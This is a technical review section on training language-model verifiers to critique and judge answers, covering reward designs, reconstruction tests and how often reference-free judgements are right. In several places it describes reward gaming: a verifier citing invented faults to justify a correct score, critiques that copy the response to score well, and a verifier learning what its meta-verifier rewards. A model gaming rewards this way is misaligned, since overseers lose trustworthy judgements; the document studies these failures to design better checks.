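In Xie and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only revisions improved the verifier's advice a good deal but hardly improved its verdicts. They scored the verdicts with F1, which falls when the verifier misses cases or raises false alarms, and averaged it over passing and failing programs. Fine-tuning on critiques informed by test results raised the score from 61.2 to 68.6, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised it only to 69.1.

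Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, looked into this weakness using school mathematics. Let r(y) be 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference and 0 otherwise. They tried three rewards:

- r(y₁)
- r(y₁) − r(y₀)
- 1 if y₀ is wrong and y₁ is correct, 0.2 if both are correct, and 0 if y₁ is wrong

When the reward was r(y₁) or the difference r(y₁) − r(y₀), the verifier became too cautious, protecting correct answers but leading to few corrections of wrong ones. It makes sense that these rewards behaved alike, because a critique can't change whether y₀ was correct, so subtracting r(y₀) never changes which critique scores best. The reward that gives 1 for a correction made the verifier too aggressive, and its critiques led the solver to spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. Under each of these rewards, the verifier got better at judging either correct responses or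 wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

In the tank problem, for example, a verifier might write "check the rates again" about Response B and then approve it. A capable solver may reread the query, notice the leak and answer 20 minutes. The critique then receives full reward, although the verifier's verdict was wrong.

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In Stage I the reward is d(c), which is 1 if the judgement of y₀ is right and 0 otherwise. In Stage II, training maximises

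r(y₁) + 0.2 · d(c) − β · KL

where KL measures how far the verifier has moved from its Stage I state and β sets the penalty for moving. The results below are for a model with 3 billion parameters on a standard mathematics test.

| How the verifier was trained | Correct after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 36.9% | – |
| Revision reward only (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
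| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Using both rewards may matter more than training in two stages. Stage II alone, which includes the verdict reward, gives most of the improvement over CTRL. The full method also outperformed CTRL with a 7-billion-parameter model, with 58.4% of answers correct after revision (against 53.9%) and 85.2% of verdicts correct (against 71.4%).

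CTRL and Critique-RL both need a reference throughout training, but not once the verifier is in use. CTRL uses unit tests as the reference, and Critique-RL uses known answers.

Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, or RCO, does without. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, have the solver write M = 5 revisions from each critique, and ask a judge model whether each revision is better than the original. The critique's utility is

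CU(c) = (1/M) · Σⱼ PS(y₁ⱼ, y₀)

where PS is 1 if the judge prefers revision j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which makes ten comparisons per critique. Training then moves the verifier from its original probabilities p(c) towards

p*(c) = p(c) · exp(CU(c)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β were 0.5, a critique with utility 0.9 would gain a factor of e, about 2.7, over one with utility 0.4.

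Yu and colleagues tested RCO on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a verifier built on Llama-2-7B, average utility rose from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training the same verifier on a judge's direct preferences between critiques gave only 72.3%, so scoring critiques by their effects worked better than scoring them by how good they looked. But a judge's preference is much weaker evidence than a passed test. A judge that overlooks the leak may prefer a tidier version of Response B, and a critique about tidiness alone would then score well.

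### Scoring the critique with a second model

A mathematical proof often has no final number to compare with a reference. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If s is their score and s′ is the verifier's, the basic reward is

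R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This leaves an obvious loophole. When a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn full reward by giving the right low score and supporting it with faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier, a second model that writes a meta-critique. It checks whether the alleged faults are real and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became

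R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the output contains the required parts and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a correct score earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives its critique a 0.

The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier gave those grades and had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly. New grades from experts would have been stronger evidence.

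This training requires no reference proofs, but it does require expert grades for proofs and critiques, though fewer as training went on. In the last two rounds, the verifier wrote many critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked the ones that alleged a fault. A proof received the lowest score given by any critique if enough of the critiques with that score passed the check. If no alleged fault passed, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

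Later attempts to use the idea have had mixed results. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tried a similar reward with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier. It had little effect on how many hard mathematics problems an 8-billion-parameter model solved after revision. This suggests that a strong general model can't simply replace a trained meta-verifier. It doesn't refute the idea, because GPT-5.2 had not learned from expert grades of critiques, and the experiment counted solved problems rather than true critiques.

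*OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system for images in which the verifier supports its verdict with boxes, points or lines on the picture, which a simple rule can check. The paper's own verifier splits an image request into yes-or-no questions and is rewarded for each correct answer, as well as for its overall score. This method requires a label for every question and produced a small gain. The verifier scored 0.684 on a test of visual checking, compared with 0.672 for one trained on single verdicts.

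### Showing a correct solution during training

Faults are much easier to find with a correct solution alongside. For example, the missing subtraction in Response B is easy to spot next to "12 − 3 = 9, and 180/9 = 20". Mirror-Critique, the method in *Critique to Verify*, therefore uses correct solutions to produce critiques for training a verifier. A small model is given the query, a correct solution and a response, and writes a critique that must not mention the solution. The researchers kept the critiques that ended in the right verdict, trained the verifier to imitate them without access to the solution, and then continued training with the verdict reward.

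Filtering by verdict let a fair number of bad critiques through. People checked 30 critiques from each of two filtered sets and found that 80% and 77% were accurate. The samples are small, but they leave little doubt that the filter misses errors.

The researchers tested the verifier by using it to weight the votes among 16 solutions to each problem. For a solver with 1.5 billion parameters, plain majority voting was right 55.7% of the time. Voting weighted by the verifier was right 55.5% of the time after imitation alone and 58.2% after the verdict training. The improvement therefore came with the verdict reward, although imitation made that stage possible. Without imitation, the base model often repeated its prompt or the solution, and it almost never wrote a usable critique to reward.

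The verifier could also withhold an answer when too few of its critiques approved it. The average score was 0.327 after the full training and 0.205 after imitation alone, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one.

Wu and Raghunathan's method, Self-Trained Verification, uses the correct solution more directly. The same model plays two parts. As the student, it sees the query q and the response y. As the teacher, it also sees a correct solution y*. The student writes the critique, and training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. If V_θ is the student and V* the teacher, the quantity to minimise is

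L(θ) = average of D( V_θ(· | q, y) ‖ V*(· | q, y, y*) ) + λ · L_verdict

where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, L_verdict comes from the ordinary verdict reward, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the student has written "The mistake is that the response" about the tank. The teacher has seen the subtraction and will probably favour "ignores the leak", while the student may lean towards "rounds too early". Training shifts the student towards the leak, and it does so at the point where the student's own critique was going wrong.

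The verifier and solver were both Qwen3-8B. On problems that the solver got right less than a fifth of the time, repeated revision reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On science questions that the solver had failed in every trial attempt, it reached 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one. Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly. Imitating the teacher's finished critiques didn't help at all, which fits the weak result of imitation in Mirror-Critique. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a verifier trained only on the teacher's text makes mistakes once its own wording departs from that text.

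To separate the value of the critique from that of the verdict, they also gave the solver correct verdicts throughout and varied only the accompanying text. On the easier group of mathematics problems, the solver did 5.2 percentage points better with untrained critiques than with only a notice that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Trained critiques added another 3.2 points. Because the verdicts were identical, this further gain is unusually clean evidence that training improved the critiques themselves.

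Both methods need a correct worked solution for each training problem, which is harder to supply than a final answer. A final answer is enough to show that 15 minutes is wrong, but not where the reasoning failed.

### Learning from critiques that people wrote

Wang and colleagues turned their measurement into a reward:

R = R_rationale · R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is higher when the verifier recovers more of the human reasons and puts them near the top of its list. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between two responses, a 30-billion-parameter verifier scored 82.0% when trained with both parts of the reward and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. Training with both parts raised consistency to 0.37, while verdict-only training lowered it to 0.21. The verdict reward was also necessary, because when the researchers rewarded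 only the reasons, the verifier began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

This approach needs a human critique for every training item, and few collections of human preferences include them. EnGRICH stretches a small supply, using 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference. One helper model learns from the human critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the verifier's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with those marks, the critique's score is

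F = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The verifier receives a reward of −1 for unreadable output, 0 for the wrong preference and 1 + λF for the right one, where λ sets the weight of the critique. Suppose the checklist for the two tank responses has three points: B ignores the leak, the tank gains 9 litres a minute, and A's answer of 20 minutes is correct. If a critique makes two of these points and omits the third, F is 4/5. If it gets the third point wrong instead, F is 4/6, so a false claim lowers F more than an omission does.

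Preference-only comparisons have no human critique to supply a checklist, so the first helper learns to write checklists that score critiques with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. If every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict, the verifier rewrites one of them using the marked checklist, without being told which response is better. A rewrite that reaches the right verdict replaces the original, so GRPO can learn from the contrast between right and wrong verdicts in the group.

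A 12-billion-parameter verifier averaged 70.3% over seven tests when trained with EnGRICH and 67.4% when trained with a verdict-only reward. A reward based on rationale consistency reached 66.6%, though it could use only the 12,000 comparisons that had human critiques. Li and colleagues found that 17.1% of correct verdicts came with a critique that agreed poorly with the human one. Removing F from the reward raised this to 25.8%. On a test of following instructions, a policy that started at 84.8% fell to 83.7% when trained with rewards from the verdict-only verifier and rose to 87.1% when trained with rewards from the EnGRICH verifier.

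EnGRICH doesn't need reference answers, but every item needs a human preference, and a fifth of them need a human critique as well.

### Subjects that have no reference answers

Most of these verifiers learned to judge answers without a reference by training on problems that had one. A developer who wants critiques of travel posts or legal advice could train a verifier on mathematics or code, but there is little evidence that the skill transfers. Xie and colleagues' verifier, trained only on programming, picked the better of two answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics; guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues' training raised rationale consistency by 0.12 on material similar to the training data, but by only 0.014 on creative writing.

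Another option is to pay people for grades, preferences or critiques. This is probably the safest choice where mistakes would be serious, and EnGRICH suggests that even a modest number of critiques can help a lot. Replacing those people with a model is riskier, since even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

RCO shows that training can also use a model's judgement of the revision. But a revision may be better for reasons unrelated to the critique. A good writer told to "add more detail" to a post about Hawaii may improve it just by having a second try. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found that a judge rated larger models' critiques more highly, but these critiques led to little extra improvement on average when the revising model stayed the same. Having a larger model revise from the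 same critique led to much greater improvement.

To compute TAIScore, a reward for training verifiers, a judge model reads the request, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether that aspect of the text improves, and whether everything still fits the request. It then gives a score from 1 to 10, which the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO uses as the reward. An 8-billion-parameter verifier trained this way led to better writing and research reports than a 120-billion-parameter verifier without this training. It also beat verifiers trained only on the quality of the revision or only on the quality of the critique.

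TAIScore needs no reference answers, and it gives credit more sensibly than RCO when the solver could have improved the text unaided. But the judge still has to recognise real weaknesses, and nothing in the training corrects its mistakes. *ScalePRM*, which trains a verifier on labels made without references, faces a similar problem, as do methods that train one model as both solver and verifier. Kim and colleagues also relied on model judges for their tests, so a blind spot the judges share could have gone unnoticed in both training and testing.

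## Reconstructing the response from the query, critique and judgement

Another way to test a critique is to give a model the query q, the critique c and the judgement j, but not the response r, and ask it to reconstruct r. If the critique describes r closely, the model should be able to recover it. If the critique is vague, the model will have to guess, and if the critique describes some other response, the model will reconstruct that one instead.

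Researchers call this kind of round trip cycle consistency. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) gives the example of back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back, and training penalises any difference from the original. In the paper's own system, a model writes an ordinary-language explanation of a formal certificate, the record that verification software leaves of its result. The system then turns the explanation back into a certificate, and a formal verifier tests whether the two certificates are equivalent.

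A literature search found no experiment that reconstructs a response from all three inputs to check whether the judgement is correct. The tank example and the derivations that follow are therefore reasoning, not reported results.

### Two ways to compare

The simplest test is to have the model reconstruct the response several times and count how often the result matches the original. For the tank problem, comparing final answers is enough. A reconstructed travel post about Hawaii would never match the original word for word, so someone has to decide how similar the two must be to count as a match, and a model can get that decision wrong.

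The other test skips the writing. It computes how much the critique and judgement raise the probability of the original response:

G = [log p(r | q, c, j) − log p(r | q)] / |r|

Here |r| is the number of tokens in the response, and dividing by it puts long and short responses on the same scale. The second term is the baseline, the response's log-probability given the query alone. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) train a model to keep a running summary of what it reads, and part of its reward is a similar log ratio that measures how well the summary predicts later questions or answers. They explain that without the baseline, even a summary containing nothing useful would score well if those questions or answers were easy to predict.

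Suppose Response B, "180/12 = 15 minutes", is ten tokens long and has a probability of 0.02 given the query alone. If adding the critique and judgement "It ignores the leak; incorrect" raises this probability to 0.5, then G is log(25)/10, or about 0.32. A vague critique that raises it to 0.04 gives a G of about 0.07, and one that lowers it to 0.001 gives about −0.30.

### The tank problem in reverse

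Here are four critiques that a verifier might write of Response B, and the answers they would lead back to.

| Critique and judgement of Response B | Reconstructed answer | Matches B? | Is the judgement right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It ignores the leak"; incorrect | 15 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| "It uses the net rate"; correct | 20 minutes | No | No |
| "180/12 is right"; correct | 15 minutes | Yes | No |
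| "The rates need more care"; incorrect | 15, 60 or something else | Sometimes | Yes |

The critique's claim "It uses the net rate" is false, because B never subtracts the leak. A model that follows this critique subtracts the leak and gets 20 minutes, but B's answer is 15. This mismatch reveals the error in the critique without a reference answer.

The critique "180/12 is right" passes because it leads back to B's answer of 15 minutes, even though the judgement is wrong. It accurately describes what B did and then calls it correct. Reconstruction therefore tests whether a critique fits the response, but not whether the response is correct. A verifier that makes the same mistake as the solver is likely to write this kind of critique.

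The vague critique, by contrast, has a correct judgement but will often fail the test, because many wrong responses fit the same words. Discarding it may be fine if the developer wants informative critiques, but it loses a correct label if correct labels are all they want.

### Critiques that copy the response

A critique can also pass by repeating the response. For example, "The response says 180/12 = 15 minutes" is enough to reconstruct B, whichever judgement follows. If G were the reward for training a verifier, copying the response would be the easiest way to get a high reward.

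Jeong and colleagues describe a related failure in summaries. A model rewarded only for making a target predictable can invent plausible text that encodes the target but has little to do with what it read. They add a second reward that ties the summary to its source. That wouldn't help here, because a copied response is already tied to its source as closely as possible.

Deleting quotations from the critique before reconstruction would help a little. But a useful critique often has to quote the faulty step, and a paraphrase such as "it divides the volume by the inflow" reveals B just as well. A strict limit on the critique's length might work for long responses, but it would hardly work for one as short as B.

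Some real critiques would probably pass in this way. Wu and Raghunathan print several in which an untrained verifier contradicts its own judgement. In one, the response to a packing problem was 6 and the true answer was 12. The verifier judged the response "incorrect", but concluded in its critique that 6 was the correct answer. A model that reads this critique can easily recover the 6, so the critique would probably pass the test even though it contradicts the judgement.

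### What Bayes' rule shows

Bayes' rule reverses a conditional probability. Here it expresses the probability of a response given a judgement in terms of the probability of the judgement given the response:

p(r | q, c, correct) = p(correct | q, c, r) · p(r | q, c) / p(correct | q, c)

The same equation holds for "incorrect". Dividing the first by the second cancels p(r | q, c) and leaves

p(r | q, c, correct) / p(r | q, c, incorrect) = (odds of "correct" after seeing r) / (odds of "correct" before seeing r)

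The odds are the probability of "correct" divided by the probability of "incorrect". Suppose the verifier has read the query and the vague critique but not the response, and gives "correct" a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. After also reading B, it lowers the probability to 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Dividing 1/19 by 1/4 gives about 0.21, so B must be almost five times as likely under "incorrect" as under "correct".

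This limits what the reverse direction can add. If one model supplies all the probabilities and they are consistent, the ratio adds no information beyond how much reading the response changed the verifier's odds of "correct". If reading B raises the verifier's probability of "correct", B will also be more probable given "correct" than given "incorrect", however wrong B is. The ratio is also uninformative when the critique already determines the judgement. After the critique "It ignores the leak", the judgement "incorrect" is almost certain with or without the response, so the response barely changes the odds and the ratio stays near 1.

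Bayes' rule also gives another form for the numerator of G:

log p(r | q, c, j) − log p(r | q) = log p(c, j | q, r) − log p(c, j | q)

The right-hand side compares how likely the verifier is to write this critique and judgement about r with how likely it is to write them about responses to the query in general. The formula doesn't include the correct answer. The vague critique scores near zero because it fits so many responses. "It uses the net rate; correct" scores below zero for B because a competent verifier writes it mostly about responses like A. "180/12 is right; correct" scores well for B because a verifier that misses the leak writes it about B and very little else.

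### Why a real model may break the rule

Both results assume that the probabilities come from one joint distribution over responses, critiques and judgements. A language model doesn't guarantee this, because it computes the forward and reverse probabilities from different prompts, and ordinary training doesn't force them to agree.

An experiment by Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, suggests that the disagreement can be large. They told an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, what critique its answer should receive, and then gave it a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. It got 76.2% right when the critique was full of praise, and 77.4% right when the critique called the answer incoherent, incomplete and unfocused.

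By Bayes' rule, praised answers should be right much more often than the others. If the model is right 76% of the time, and a judge praises 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, then about 97% of the praised answers should be right, but only 26% of the others. The model showed no such gap, presumably because its developers had trained it to answer well whatever the prompt. The critiques in this experiment were also very general, and a specific one such as "it ignores the leak" might have had more effect.

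If the model ignored the critique, the reconstruction test would only compare the response's answer with a new solution to the problem. For the tank problem, the model would correctly return 20 minutes every time, so the true critique of Response B would fail and even a false critique of Response A would pass.

The order in which a model learns to predict text can also affect how well it predicts. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict text backwards, from the last token to the first, and compared them with forward models of the same size trained on the same data. Both orders can in theory assign the same probability to a whole text, but the backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher prediction error.

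Inconsistency can also help reveal errors, because when the two directions disagree, at least one is mistaken. If a verifier were perfectly consistent, working backwards would add no information. It is an open question whether such disagreements reveal errors often enough to be useful.

### Training a model to work backwards

The weak response to critiques can be trained away. Luo and colleagues built a feedback-conditional policy, a model that learns to produce a response from the query and a critique of that response. They sampled responses from a base model and had GPT-5-nano comment on each one. They then put the comment before the query and trained the model to write the original response, which means minimising

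−log p(r | q, c)

With perfect training, the result would be

p(r | q, c) ∝ p₀(r | q) · p(c | q, r)

where p₀ is the model that produced the responses. This is Bayes' rule again. After the training, accuracy on the 500 problems was 68.5% under praise and 17.1% under harsh criticism. The model also followed comments about style. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the responses contained code, compared with 22.7% under plain praise.

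Luo and colleagues aimed to improve the model's answers rather than to test critiques. In a second stage, they asked the model for responses that would earn praise, collected new comments on those responses and trained on the results. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 27.0% for the base model, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%. When the base model was instead trained in the forward direction, to write critiques, using the same sort of brief comments, its accuracy fell to 9.1%.

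The method replaces scores with comments, but its first stage still requires knowing which responses are correct. The researchers discarded problems where the sampled responses were all correct or all incorrect, and chose one correct and one incorrect response to each remaining problem for comment. They also assumed that the comments were honest, and didn't use the trained probabilities to find false ones.

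*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong. This would be a serious fault in a model that answers people's questions, but reconstruction comes close to requiring it. The false critique "It uses the net rate" fails the test only if the model follows it and arrives at 20 minutes.

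*ALIVE* (Duan, Ye and Zhao, 2026) adds the same loss to a larger training scheme. One model hides a passage in a text, tries several times to fill the gap, and reviews its attempts. It earns rewards for good answers and also learns to reproduce each attempt, right or wrong, from the task and the critique. The model sees the hidden passage when it reviews, so the critiques depend on a reference, although nobody had to label the data. A critique may also reveal the answer, which would let the model reproduce a correct attempt by copying from the critique.

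ALIVE scored 78.4% on the 500 mathematics problems and 46.0% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 76.5% and 39.1% for the feedback-conditional policy. However, ALIVE also generates its own tasks and uses different rewards, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of learning to reproduce responses.

The closest published method is response deduction, a task that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used to train verifiers in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*. The verifier receives the query, a critique, a judgement and the instructions for the original evaluation, and has to write the response or pair of responses that the critique was about. Training raises the probability of the original response relative to a weaker model's attempt to reconstruct it. Response deduction made up 15% of the roughly 680,000 training examples, and the rest taught the verifier to write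 critiques and give judgements.

The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier without response deduction. Including response deduction raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 80.9% when the verifier compared two responses, and from 84.8% to 85.4% when it answered yes-or-no questions about one response. When the verifier scored responses on a scale, its average correlation with human or GPT-4 ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.68. The differences are small, and repeating the training might not reproduce all of them.

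Wang, Xu and colleagues used only evaluations whose judgement matched a known label, so their experiment had no false judgements for reconstruction to detect. Testing the tank argument would require comparing how well responses can be reconstructed from critiques with right and wrong judgements. The most informative cases would be critiques that are specific but approve wrong answers, since these should pass the reconstruction check if the argument is right.

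### Reconstructing the query instead

Some researchers reconstruct the query from the response, without using a critique. This would probably catch the mistake in Response B, which never mentions the leak. A model that reads only "180/12 = 15 minutes" is likely to guess a query about a tank that fills at 12 litres a minute. Comparing this guess with the original query would reveal the missing leak, even if the verifier that judged B overlooked it too.

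However, this test would miss the division error in "180/(12 − 3) = 18 minutes", because the response still contains everything needed to reconstruct the query. The answer "20 minutes" alone is correct but gives a model almost nothing to reconstruct the query from. The test therefore suits responses that show their reasoning, and it is better at finding ignored conditions than bad arithmetic.

Yin and colleagues used their backward model for this purpose. A forward model writes 64 responses, and each gets the score

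S = p_forward(r | q)^(1−λ) · p_backward(q | r)^λ

where λ sets the weight of the backward model. If the two models were consistent, Bayes' rule would give

log S = log p(r | q) − λ · log p(r) + constant

The second term penalises responses that are likely whatever the query, such as stock phrases. In one case, the solution that the forward model ranked highest did not account for a download having to restart. The backward model gave it a lower score because the original problem was hard to reconstruct from it.

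With QwenMath, a model specialised in mathematics, choosing by this score gave the correct answer on 80.8% of the 500 problems, compared with 78.0% for a single response made of the most likely token at each step and 73.9% for a random choice among the 64. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the score raised accuracy from 16.7% for the single response to 23.3%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30. Yin and colleagues didn't compare the method with a trained verifier. They prove that the score favours a correct response over an equally likely wrong one, but the proof assumes the point in doubt, that the wrong response makes the query harder to reconstruct.

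Two other methods have a model write out the query from a solution. *CCQA* (2025) does this when a small model's solutions show no clear majority answer, and selects the solution whose reconstructed query is most similar to the original. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) compares the reconstructed query with the original as the first of three filters on training data. The second filter checks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and the third checks whether the response fully solves the problem. A solution must pass every filter each time the model applies it. This seems a sensible use of reconstruction, since the later filters can check for mistakes that it would miss.

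### Scoring a response by another model's surprise

The baseline in G, log p(r | q), can itself carry information about whether a response is true, provided that a different model computes it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read an answer and measure how surprising it finds the tokens:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p_v(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁))

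Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_v is the second model's probability. In one example, a model gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model gave "1942" a low probability, which flagged the error. The method needs no critique, and the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

Gorbett and Jana measured the chance that a wrong answer would get a higher score than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. On a broad multiple-choice test, the average over pairs of models was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the uncertainty of the model that had answered. The best of the pairs they highlight reached 0.90. On school mathematics with written-out reasoning, the highlighted pairs reached only 0.65 to 0.70, even when the second model could solve 90% of the problems itself. The tank example illustrates one possible reason. A model that accounts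 for the leak should give the 12 in "180/12" a low probability, but once "180/12" is in the text, it will give "= 15" a high probability. In a long solution, one unlikely token has little effect on the average over all tokens.

Surprising responses are wrong more often, and they leave more room for a critique to raise their probability, so ranking different responses by G could favour incorrect ones. G makes more sense for comparing several critiques of the same response, where the baseline is identical.

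In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) use GRPO to train a policy, giving it more reward for tokens to which the second model assigns higher probability. They define Cross-Model Entropy as the negative log-probability of the response under the second model, although the earlier paper used the same name for that model's general uncertainty. Two language models compared the trained policies' answers to 805 open-ended requests with those of their untrained versions. Counting ties as half a win, the trained policies won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons.

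Not all of that gain came from what the second model had learned. One policy won 70.0% of its comparisons with the best second model, but it still won 55.8% when the second model was untrained, with random weights. The policies were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is rather than whether it is correct, and that longer training might push a policy towards imitating the second model's style.

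## How often judgements made without a reference are right

Reference-free judgements have no single error rate, because a verifier can catch most of one solver's mistakes and miss most of another's. Many published figures also come from models of 2024 and 2025. Still, without a reference, most verifiers are better at recognising correct answers than at catching wrong ones.

### What a reference adds

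The most direct way to measure how much a reference helps a verifier is to run the same verifier with and without one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this on 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, and the other 40 came from a standard set on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered every question. Experts graded each of the 1,200 responses three times, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as verifiers.

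The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of verdicts on which the verifier and experts agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The table covers questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that its answers could also serve as references.

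| Reference the verifier received | κ where it could answer the question itself | κ where it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, the verifiers agreed reasonably well with experts on questions the verifiers could answer themselves, and poorly on the rest. Questions a model can't answer are probably also harder to judge, but a good reference restored most of the lost agreement, so the verifiers did poorly mainly because they didn't know the answer.

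Having models write their own references didn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses to questions it could not answer, using its own answer as the reference lowered κ from 0.86 to 0.16. Published references also need checking, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references in the standard set were wrong or poorly reasoned. In their comparison, the experts also graded with the human-written reference in front of them, so some of the extra agreement may come from reading the same text.

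*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports results consistent with these. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where guessing gives 0.5. On 500 pairs, a verifier scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Some of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept.

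Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested verifiers in three languages and found that without a reference they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, though usually fewer, and a sample of human grades generally supported the changes. A developer who had only the reference-free verdicts could not have told that so many would be reversed.

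### References for tasks with many good answers

A reference for an open-ended request is only one example of a good response. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested whether such an example still helps models judge responses. Eleven open models chose the better of two responses in five collections that people had already labelled. They agreed with the human choice 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time with one from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The instructions mattered a good deal, since agreement was only 74.0% with an older prompt that supplied the same references but said little about how to use them.

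The researchers then trained two small models on their own verdicts. Each model first learned to imitate references from DeepSeek-V3, then compared pairs of responses and learned to prefer the winners. With references to guide the verdicts, this second stage added an average of 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness. Training on reference-free verdicts added 5.3 and 3.6 points less on the two tests, so it still produced roughly three-quarters of the improvement. A verifier that is wrong on a quarter of comparisons can therefore still be useful for such training. But language models also score both tests, and they may favour the same kinds of responses as the verifiers.

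*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reaches a less favourable conclusion from 310 summaries, where a reference led the verifier to flag correct sentences as wrong. The effect was weak, and it was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing which of two responses is more like a good example is a safer use of a reference than flagging every sentence that differs from it.

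### Stronger solvers make less visible mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study of what affects the error rate. In it, 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open ones) each solved problems and judged the solutions of all 15. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every problem had a known answer, which the judging models never saw.

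Verifiers caught a smaller share of stronger solvers' mistakes. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison includes only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't simply due to strong solvers failing on harder problems.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer. If the verifier also rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 82% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, 64% of those it accepts are correct, hardly better than the 60% without a verifier.

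Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake solvers make. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make obvious errors. Strong solvers more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it. Response B makes this second kind of mistake, because 180/12 is 15. A weak solver might have written "180/12 = 18", which a verifier could reject without checking for the leak.

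Verifiers made the opposite error, rejecting correct responses, more often on harder problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies that draws on this one, reports that they rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. One cause was that verifiers solved the problem again and got it wrong, which happened in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the verifiers caught.

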